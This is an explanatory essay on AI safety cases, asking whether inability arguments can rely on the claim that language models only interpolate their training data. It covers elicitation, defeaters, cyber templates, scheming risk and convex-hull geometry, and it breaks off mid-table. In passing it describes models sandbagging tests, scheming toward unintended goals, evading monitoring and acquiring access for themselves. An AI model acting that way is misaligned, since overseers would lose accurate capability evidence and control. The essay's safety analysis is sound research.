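# Can AI safety cases rest on the claim that models only interpolate their training data?

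## What is an inability argument, and what would the interpolation claim add to it?

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, AI companies and government institutes have been adapting the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The simplest safety case for such a model is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is too weak to do serious harm, whatever people try to do with it.

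Inability arguments usually rest on tests that the model failed. A developer could also try to base one on the general view that language models only interpolate. On this view, models produce only what lies between or close to their training examples, so they cannot put together a really new plan. If this view is right, the developer could rule out every catastrophe that would require such a plan.

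### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between these units (the "weights"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of development. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, its task is mostly to predict what comes next, and after each mistake the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little.

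The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as demonstrations of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The reward sometimes comes from human raters, and in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of the answer. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers build a scaffold around the finished model. This software lets the model call tools, store notes and work through a task in many rounds.

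Statisticians picture training examples as draws from a source, called the training distribution, that yields some kinds of text often, some rarely and some never. A sonnet about autumn is well within this distribution, while a proof in a notation that someone invented this morning is out-of-distribution, at least in its notation. A task can be unfamiliar in one respect, such as its length or the way it combines steps, and familiar in every other.

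The edge of a modern model's training distribution is hard to find. Nobody can read trillions of words, and many companies publish little about what they trained on. The training data also includes much more than a snapshot of the internet, because reinforcement learning adds the model's own successful attempts and developers mix in synthetic text written by other programs.

### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

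The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the case holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A developer who relies on the interpolation claim therefore has to establish it, and can't just point out that nobody has refuted it.

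*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available arguments into four kinds and explains them with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. Inability means the AI system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. Control means the system might do harm if it were free, but monitoring and isolation prevent it, as jail would prevent the robber. Trustworthiness means the system could do harm but reliably behaves well, like a robber who could steal the diamond but does not. Deference means people accept the word of an AI adviser whose judgment they have good reason to trust, as they might if the head of the security service vouched for the diamond.

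Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as models grew stronger. They rated inability arguments poorly for how well they would extend to stronger models, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those developers could no longer make a plain inability argument from test results for those models and that danger.

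### The standard inability argument

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down. Writing it down is useful because the argument has more steps than one might expect.

A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, starts by listing strategies that could lead to the harm. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, a model copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has significant resources. Nobody wants to test that directly, so the red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategy either. In this example, the proxy task is to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. A model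 that cannot do this presumably cannot copy itself across the internet and earn money either.

The evaluators then run the test, and the model has to fail because it lacks the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on an occasion. A failed test directly measures only performance. To infer that the model lacks competence, evaluators need elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time.

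Elicitation can change a result substantially. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of security flaws on which testers first reported that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5 percent of one class of flaw. A different team then gave the same model a new scaffold, and the model exploited 71 percent of these flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

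Newer models show a less dramatic version of the same effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) allowed per attempt. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, with wide variation between models. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On a software engineering benchmark where testers already use large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. A customary budget can therefore be ample in one field and understate what models can do in another, and an evaluator does not know which until someone has tested a larger budget.

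Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning as the best available check. The red team solves the proxy tasks itself, trains the model on those solutions, and tests whether it can then do the tasks. If it still fails, that is fairly strong evidence of inability. But the model may have failed because it had too few demonstrations, because the training went badly, or because it was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It may also be able to solve the task by a route that the demonstrators did not use.

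Even a sound evaluation shows only what one model could not do when it was tested. The developer must also argue that the inability will last through the deployment window, the period for which the safety case is supposed to hold. During that time users may invent better scaffolds, and if the weights are public, they can retrain the model. Evaluators usually address this with a margin of safety, by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and writing a new safety case when that allowance runs out.

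The remaining question is whether the list of strategies is complete. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some, and ask only that the team be sufficiently competitive with the people who might misuse the model and with the model itself. For strategies that an AI system might devise on its own, much depends on their brief suggestion that developers could evaluate the system's ability to plan and then call such strategies unlikely.

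### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers often lay out such reasoning in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. In an invented example, the claim is that a model cannot help an amateur find security flaws in a power station's software. The evidence is that it solved none of forty hacking exercises. The argument connecting them is that the exercises call for the same skills as the real job. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls a step like this substitution, because it replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can. The step depends on a side-claim that the exercises represent the real conditions.

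A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types, all of which could arise in the power station example. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim outright, as it would if an amateur had already found such a flaw with the model's help. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, for example because the evaluators cut off every attempt after five minutes. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim does not follow from the test results, even though the results may be perfectly good, for example because the exercises were artificial puzzles that look nothing like industrial software.

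There is a useful way to ask how much a failed test is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss takes the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true, and compares it with the probability of the same evidence if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A value near 1 means strong support and a value near 0 means almost none. Let c be "the model lacks the ability" and e be "the model failed every test". A model without the ability fails for certain, so P(e | c) is 1. Now suppose the elicitation was half-hearted, and a model that did have the ability would still have failed 60 percent of the time. The measure comes to 0.25. With thorough elicitation that cuts the 60 percent to 5, it rises to about 0.9. The test result is identical in both cases. (These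 numbers are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mostly prefer rough judgments such as "low" and "high".)

Doubts about the components of an inability argument also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that being 95 percent sure of the whole fragment requires being 99.3 percent sure of each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

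### The argument from interpolation

The standard argument therefore has a gap. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (late 2026) calls this a commonplace and adds that a claim of inability "is only as good as the effort spent asking". The problem is worst for unfamiliar dangers. Goemans and colleagues test for conventional cyberattacks but rely on monitoring for novel ones, because no one can write a test for an attack that no one has thought of.

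The interpolation claim looks like just the thing to fill it. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The model can only interpolate its training data.
2. The serious harm in question requires a plan that is not an interpolation of that data.
3. So the model cannot cause the harm.

A true general limit on language models would be attractive because it would cover tasks that evaluators never tried and strategies that the red team missed. Similarly, a physicist can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without building it, because the conservation of energy applies even to machines that nobody has designed yet. If the limit held for the model together with its tools and any amount of computing time, it would also cover next year's scaffolds.

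The interpolation claim would also partly answer a complaint from safety engineers. Feakins and colleagues object that developers call AI systems safe because they could not find problems at deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Arguing that a model cannot do something because of how it works at least offers the right sort of reason.

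The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises as stated. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making each step deductive by stating whatever side-claims it needs, and this step needs two. The first is that "interpolate", which has several senses, means the same thing in both premises. The second is that nobody else supplies the missing plan. Premise 1 does not rule out a person causing the harm by bringing a new plan and having the model carry out the familiar steps.

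Even if both side-claims are true, the two premises need separate evidence. Premise 1 is about a model, and supporting it requires studying how models handle problems whose relation to the training data is known. Even a flawless experiment of this kind would not support premise 2, which is about a harm and a body of text. That takes people who understand how attacks or weapons programmes succeed and who also know roughly what the training data contains. Premise 2 covers every plan that would be enough to do the damage, so it is false if even one such plan is in the data or close to it.

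The premises are also in tension, because a definition of "interpolation" that makes one more plausible makes the other less so. If the word covers any recombination of steps that appear somewhere in the data, premise 1 is fairly easy to believe. But most plans that people have ever made recombine known steps, so it becomes hard to name a catastrophe that would need anything more. If the word instead means staying close to particular training examples, premise 2 is more plausible, because plenty of harmful plans fall outside that definition. Premise 1 is then a strong claim that one good counterexample could refute. A developer who wants to use the argument has to show that both premises are true under a single definition.

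## Who makes the interpolation claim, and where do safety arguments depend on it?

Many researchers think that language models cannot get far beyond their training data, but fewer conclude that the models are therefore safe. The two claims need to be kept separate, because a developer who quotes a famous sceptic in a safety case may be quoting someone who made only the first.

### From in-context learning to a claim about safety

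Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, is one researcher who takes the further step. The argument started with emergent abilities, skills that large models seem to have without being trained for them. If such abilities appear unpredictably as models grow, the next model might be able to plan something terrible. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) presented a less alarming explanation. Tayyar Madabushi, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and colleagues had run thousands of experiments, and they attributed the apparent new skills to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

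*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) describes a study that compared base models with models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Base models could not do the benchmark tasks unless the prompt contained worked examples. The fine-tuned models could do a range of tasks without examples, but these overlapped heavily with the tasks that base models could do with examples. The researchers inferred that a common mechanism was responsible. On this reading, instruction tuning made the models' existing abilities easier to use and added no new ability to worry about.

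The university's announcement concluded that language models are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and that developers could keep deploying larger ones without safety concerns, though people might still misuse them. Gurevych said more cautiously in the same announcement that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, conceded that a completely different technology might one day be dangerous, but saw no indication that this was likely or even possible. The advice to policymakers was to concentrate on existing threats such as fake news.

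*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* supplies the theory behind this advice. It rejects the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely produce the likeliest next word, and gives a counterexample. A base model that is shown 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20 and then asked for 8 + 3 answers 12, though the likeliest answer in ordinary text is surely 11. To get 12, the model has to use the rule in the examples, which is to add the numbers and then add one.

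Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues don't think this takes advanced reasoning either. They call it context-directed extrapolation, in which training gives a model a vast set of priors (roughly, expectations about what goes with what) and the prompt directs the model to the relevant ones. The result looks like parroting when the task closely resembles the training text, and like reasoning when the priors are rich enough to extend to the task. When the priors are missing, the model produces fluent falsehoods.

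Some of the best evidence for this view comes from experiments with random tokens. If A followed by B appears in a model's input, the model tends to produce B when A appears again, even if both are meaningless. Later work found that models do this less well when the tokens are rare in the training data. So even this abstract ability, which looks like a general copying rule that doesn't rely on memorization, depends on the training data.

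The theory also explains an odd pattern in tests of social understanding. Models succeed on the famous Sally-Anne test, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room and the question is where Sally will expect to find it. They did much worse on a less familiar test that asks them to spot a faux pas, such as telling your host that you dislike apple pie when apple pie is the dessert. The best models scored 0.4, against 0.82 for children aged nine to eleven. (Those models belonged to the Flan-T5 family, which is old and small by present standards.)

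Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale from educational theory to describe what language models lack. A student who understands what a verb is can explain the idea and recognize further verbs. A linguist who meets an unfamiliar language has to work out its parts of speech, which means applying the idea where nobody has supplied the generalization. The researchers place language models at the student's level. They argue that when a model solves a task from examples, the person who chose the examples has already worked out the generalization, as the linguist must.

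Their safety conclusion depends on this division of labour. They argue that if a model can only do what its user has laid out, it will never form its own plan, so "fears of uncontrollable emergence of agency are allayed". They extend the point to models that write out a chain of thought. Even incorrect chains can improve a model's answers, which suggests to them that the written steps steer the model toward useful priors rather than work the problem out.

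The theory is attractive because it explains the models' successes and failures by the same mechanism, but it gives a developer much less assurance than the announcement's headline suggests. The comparison of base and tuned models shows that they can do many of the same tasks, but not that they do them in the same way. The comparison gives even less reason to think that every later kind of training will leave the list of tasks unchanged. The word "predictable" is also a problem, because predicting what a model can extrapolate requires knowing its priors, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues themselves point out that much of the training data is confidential.

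The claim about agency depends on the user supplying the direction. In an agent, much of the prompt is text that the model wrote or a tool returned, and the user may have contributed only one sentence. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that their work does not cover agentic AI, and that they do not claim all future AI is harmless. But models now routinely work as agents, so leaving out agentic AI excludes many of the systems that most need a safety case. The argument does not cover misuse either, since a model that only follows instructions can follow harmful ones.

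Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) offer linguistic evidence for the same mechanism in a follow-up paper, *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*. They also recommend that evaluators judge a model's results against how common the relevant priors are in its training data. A safety case built on the theory would need tests of this kind, so developers may find the recommendation more useful than the theory's reassurance.

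### Sceptics who speak only of capability

Jeremy Howard, an early developer of language models who taught the online course fast.ai, holds the interpolation claim in something close to its pure form. In podcast remarks from early 2026, excerpted in the post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard says that models cannot really extrapolate outside their training distribution. (Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that extrapolating is what models do. The two camps are closer than they sound, but they evidently don't mean the same thing by the word.)

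Howard's reason comes from curve fitting. A curve fitted to points on a graph is usually a decent guide between the points, but beyond the last point it may go in any direction. Howard thinks a language model is the same kind of object in many more dimensions.

The main example is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Anthropic had Claude write one in the programming language Rust and presented it as clean-room work because Claude had no access to compiler source code during the project. Howard replies that Claude was trained on plenty of it, including many copies of LLVM, the widely used compiler toolkit that Chris Lattner created. According to Howard, Lattner found that Claude's compiler repeats an LLVM design choice that he now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. Howard concludes that Claude produced a sort of average between existing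 compilers and existing Rust programs.

A shared mistake is good evidence that Claude copied one piece of the design, but it doesn't show how much of the rest Claude had to work out.

Models type perhaps 90 percent of Howard's new code, and Howard thinks that recombining all recorded human knowledge can go surprisingly far, though "we don't really know yet" how far. A research engineer can work with that uncertainty, but a safety case based on the interpolation claim would have to establish where the limit lies. Howard also described AI solutions to Erdős problems, a famous collection of mathematical questions, as mash-ups of closely related known results, but that was before most of the year's AI proofs appeared.

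Howard reports that several times a day a model goes from brilliant to "worse than stupid" as the work moves outside its training data. A commenter under the post objected that anyone can say this after a failure, and that it explains nothing unless one could have predicted the failure. The commenter thought missing context was usually to blame, and found that Claude did much better after a long and careful briefing. Who is right matters a great deal for a safety case, because users can give a model more context but can't change what it read in training.

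Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI, is probably the best-known sceptic. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) sets out part of his reasoning, a comparison of how much data models and children take in. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, very roughly 100 terabytes. A child is awake for some 16,000 hours in its first four years and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, so by age four it has taken in roughly as much raw data by eye as the largest models take in as text.

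LeCun argues that text leaves things out, chiefly a grasp of the physical world. He does not argue that models cannot recombine what text contains, and he grants that the method does very well at programming and mathematics, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A developer could hardly cite him for the claim that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, since that is largely a matter of code.

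Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes closer to the interpolation claim. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *Les IA ne savent pas sauter* that Zahavy thinks current models cannot make the intellectual leap to a new idea. According to 杨, he proposes letting AI systems run simulations of the physical world, so that they build up some intuition before they derive formulas or write code. He is describing the kind of leap we associate with scientific genius, and most crimes require much less than that. In these remarks, none of the three researchers (Howard, LeCun and Zahavy) says that language models are safe because of their limits.

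### The cyber inability template

Several steps in Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber inability arguments would be much easier to defend if models only interpolated their training data, though that claim appears nowhere in the template.

The template starts from the objective that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones, meaning attacks that do not resemble known attacks. The division covers every attack, but it depends on what counts as resembling a known one. An intrusion might combine textbook steps in a new sequence. Each step would be conventional but the attack as a whole would be novel, so it isn't obvious which claim should cover it.

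The template relies on monitoring to address novel attacks. The developer also commits to revising the safety case if a novel attack appears, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues note two defeaters: harm may occur faster than monitors can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They add that earlier releases of language models did not lead to novel cyberattacks, and that whether future systems will is speculative.

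A clean record is evidence about the models it covers. Extending it to a stronger model requires a reason to think that model will resemble the earlier ones in this respect. A general limit on language models would be such a reason, but Goemans and colleagues do not appeal to one. They rest their claim on monitoring and mention the record as an aside. But a developer who fills in the template and does too little monitoring will be relying on something like the interpolation claim, whether or not the document states it.

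The conventional half begins with a list of risk models. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find security flaws in critical national infrastructure. Because nobody can test every combination, Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the easiest ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the system cannot help even with these, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern.

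That works if whatever is hard for people is also hard for models. The interpolation claim gives a reason to doubt this assumption. If a model's ability depends on how well its training data covers a task, then a sophisticated attack that security researchers have documented in detail could be easier for the model than a crude one that nobody has written up. Models showed this pattern on the tests of social understanding, where they passed the famous test and did badly on the obscure one. A developer therefore can't comfortably use the interpolation claim to dismiss novel attacks while still assuming that models find the same attacks easy or hard as people do.

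Next, the developer replaces the claim about infrastructure with a claim about proxy tasks. These are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. One set concerns discovering flaws and the other exploiting them. A typical task is to identify which file contains a flaw, or which lines of code cause it. To set the pass mark, the developer ideally measures how well a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice" do on the same tasks with only internet search. The safety claim is then that the AI system does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

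If a system fails these tasks outright, it is fairly reasonable to conclude that it would also fail in a real operation. An attack that needs several steps stalls if the system can't do one of them, at least until someone else supplies that step. But if the system does well on the isolated tasks, a developer who still wants to say it can't carry out real operations must argue that it can do the steps but can't combine them, which is a version of the interpolation claim.

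Goemans and colleagues come close to this point in one of their defeaters, where they warn that combined scores on separate tasks may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability because of interaction effects. As a remedy, they suggest outside validation of the tasks. They add in a footnote that evaluators can usually convert even complex, multi-step exercises on a cyber range (a simulated computer network) into the capture-the-flag format. Evaluators have since run models through long attacks on such ranges, so a developer in this field can test for composition directly and has little excuse for assuming the answer.

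### Inability argued from how a system works

Goemans and colleagues wrote mainly about people who attack with a model's help. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, take up systems that act on their own account. Scheming, in their sense, means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it involves complex plans with several steps. They break the risk into three factors:

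P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

A developer can make an inability argument about the first factor, by claiming that the system cannot scheme, or about the last, by claiming that it could do no serious harm if it tried. If the first factor is one in a hundred, the product can't be larger than that, whatever the other two factors are. A proof that models cannot compose new plans would greatly lower the first factor. The Bath argument fits best here because, like the work of Balesni and colleagues, it is about agency and leaves misuse aside.

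Balesni and colleagues base both inability arguments on tests. They ask that the tests cover every relevant capability, or that developers be confident that poor results on the existing tests predict poor results on the missing ones. Goemans and colleagues make a similar assumption when they start with the easiest risk models. Balesni and colleagues state theirs explicitly, and warn that it is often not straightforward to tell whether ability at one task carries over to a related one.

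In a footnote, they say that a developer could, in theory, argue inability from an understanding of the system instead. Their example, which they call trivial, is GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI released in 2019. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio.

The interpolation claim would be an argument of this type, but a weaker one than the argument that GPT-2 has no way of taking in sound. A text model has no similar barrier to writing down a new plan, because any plan that fits into words is a sequence of tokens it could produce. The developer would have to show that training never makes such a sequence likely enough to matter, and the architecture alone is not enough to show this. Balesni and colleagues also caution that arguments from what a system lacks become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, since such a system might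 acquire the missing tools or access for itself.

They also describe how a malicious person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could never have come up with, in which case the model's own planning ability would hardly matter.

### Developers turn to safeguards

When Balesni and colleagues wrote in late 2024, AI developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the practice in an early 2025 Transformer article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. The companies implicitly pointed to low benchmark scores, reasoning that a model that couldn't pass a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon.

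The scores soon rose. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the internet, models reached human level within a year of its release in 2023. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology, appeared in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research tests safeguards against uncooperative AI, predicted in the same article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

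Shlegeris's prediction held up fairly well for biological and chemical weapons, since several developers added safeguards against them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the prediction was broader than that, and a developer may still have a good inability argument about another danger or a weaker model.

Chan expected the safety argument to become that the AI cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". This argument requires different tests. Some check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In others, a red team acts as a malicious model and tries to get past the monitoring. Shlegeris compares this approach to that of a bank, which expects some of its tellers to be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. In early 2025 Chan thought that developers were "not at all" ready to depend on such tests, which were still rudimentary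 and had no common standard.

No theory of generalization seems to have played a part in this change. Developers could no longer argue that their models lacked the ability, because the models got better at the tests. The danger that prompted the new safeguards was that models would help novices, who may need only a clear explanation of a known method. But the interpolation claim becomes tempting at this stage, because a developer whose model passes the component tests can no longer point to failures but can still say that the model has only the pieces and could never assemble them into something new. This claim goes against what the test results suggest, so it needs much stronger evidence than it did when the models were failing.

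## What does "only interpolate" mean, and can it be tested?

People use "interpolate" fairly loosely when they say that a model has the pieces of a plan but could never assemble them. The word also has an exact geometric definition. Under that definition, the claim that models only interpolate is easy to test and almost certainly false, so its defenders usually need "interpolate" to mean something else.

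### Inside and outside the convex hull

Suppose a clinic records only the age of each patient, and the ages run from 25 to 60. A new patient of 45 falls between earlier patients, and a patient of 70 does not. If the clinic records two things about each patient, every patient becomes a point on a sheet of paper. The region "between" the points is then the shape that a rubber band makes when it snaps tight around them. Mathematicians call this region the convex hull, and define it in any number of dimensions as the set of all weighted averages of the training points x₁, …, x_N:

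x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N, where no α is negative and the α's add up to 1

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun say that a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of its training set or on the boundary, and extrapolates when the input lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the same definition, and remarked that the machine learning literature seemed to contain no earlier one.

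A point can lie outside the hull without looking unusual. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a dataset of patients aged 25 to 60 in which all the Hispanic patients are between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is outside the hull, even though the data contains plenty of 50-year-olds and Hispanic patients. Each additional measurement adds another way for a patient to fall outside the hull.

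Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem about how fast this problem grows. Draw N training points evenly at random from a ball in d dimensions, then draw one more point. As d becomes large:

P(new point lies in the hull) → 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d

P(new point lies in the hull) → 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13 points. Adding twenty dimensions multiplies it by roughly 850. The threshold is so large because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99 percent of it is in the outermost 5 percent of the radius. A new point therefore almost always lands near the edge, where few training points lie further out to enclose it.

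As stated, the theorem underestimates how much data interpolation requires. Its figure of roughly 2^(d/2) comes from a 1988 result about a different event, in which every point in a random sample lies outside the hull of the others. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* that the threshold for a new point in a ball is near d^((d+1)/2), which is 10^101 at d = 100. For data that follows a bell curve in every direction, the threshold is near e^(d/2), or about 5 × 10^21. These are limits for large d, so the figures for d = 100 are only a guide. The higher thresholds strengthen the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues.

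Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs), because photographs are not random points in a ball. They cropped each image to a small central patch, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share inside the hull dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels, and became negligible long before they reached the full image.

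Balestriero and colleagues then looked at the features that a trained network computes from an image, since interpolation might happen there instead. When they picked 10 of a network's 512 features at random, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. That share fell to 26 percent with 20 features and 1 percent with 30. They conclude that such networks extrapolate practically all the time, and that extrapolating does not indicate poor performance, since the networks classify images very well.

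LeCun is thus both a prominent sceptic about language models and a co-author of the best-known argument that neural networks always extrapolate. These positions are compatible because his doubts concern what text leaves out.

### The answer depends on the coordinates

An image can be outside the hull but close to it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull, but the farthest CIFAR-10 image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and contrasts it with using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

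The hull may also be computed in the wrong space. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, points out that the world's mobile phones are located in three-dimensional space, but nearly all lie on the Earth's curved two-dimensional surface. On a map, a phone in Lyon is roughly halfway between one in Lisbon and one in Warsaw. In three dimensions, every average of different phone positions is underground, so the phone in Lyon is outside the hull of the others. Many researchers think natural data is similar. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a textbook chapter, attributes the success of deep networks to real data lying near such low-dimensional surfaces and networks interpolating along them.

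Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this idea in reply to Balestriero and colleagues. Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second neural network, to compress the activity of the 128 units in the last hidden layer of image classifiers into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images.

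Bonnasse-Gahot also found that whether an image is inside the hull hardly matters to whether a network classifies it correctly. With 16 numbers per image instead of eight, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so the two groups could be compared. An image's distance from the nearest training image best predicted whether the network classified it correctly. Networks tended to do well on images just outside the hull that had a close neighbour in the training data, and badly on images deep inside it that had none.

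These were small image classifiers, and the geometric definition is even more awkward for text, because the average of two sentences is not a sentence. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe the same problem in census records, where the hull contains a person who is 20 percent nurse, 50 percent farmer and 30 percent programmer. If a researcher encodes text literally, with a yes-or-no coordinate for each word at each position, every possible text is a corner of a many-sided shape, and no corner is an average of other corners. Any new sentence a chatbot writes is then outside the hull. If the researcher instead uses the numbers inside the model, the answer depends on which numbers are used and how far they are compressed. A reviewer can't rely on a property that changes with how the text is encoded.

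People still use the geometric sense. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue that language models cannot generate valid scientific data for tasks beyond a certain horizon, which include any task outside the hull of the training data. They asked a model for the measurements from a short-circuit experiment with diodes. The voltages and currents it invented fitted together far too perfectly, and the noise did not look like a real sensor's.

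The failure on the diode experiment is real, but the hull does not explain it. Kimuya and colleagues are judging familiarity when they place the standard form of Ohm's law inside the hull, because textbooks are full of it, and the diode experiment outside, because its combination of concepts is rare. They say the experiment is also beyond their horizon because it requires causal reasoning that is missing from the data and information from after the training cutoff. We therefore can't tell from the failure which of the three caused it.

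### A ladder of looser senses

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls the dispute over interpolation and extrapolation a "proxy battle", which people have because "understanding" is too vague to argue about directly. A safety reviewer can avoid these words and ask what a model can produce, given its training data. People who say that models only interpolate have meant several different limits. The table orders them from the tightest to no limit at all.

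| The most a model can do | What would refute this | Harmful plans it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Copy text | A correct answer that appears nowhere in the data | All plans that nobody has written down |
| Handle tasks close to examples in the data | Reliable success far from every example, by a measure of distance fixed in advance | Plans unlike any documented one |
| Combine known parts in new ways, at familiar lengths | A working solution longer than any in the data | Plans longer than any in the data |
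| Combine known parts at any length | A working solution with a part that is nowhere in the data | Plans that need a new technique |
| Invent new parts | Nothing, since this sets no limit | None |

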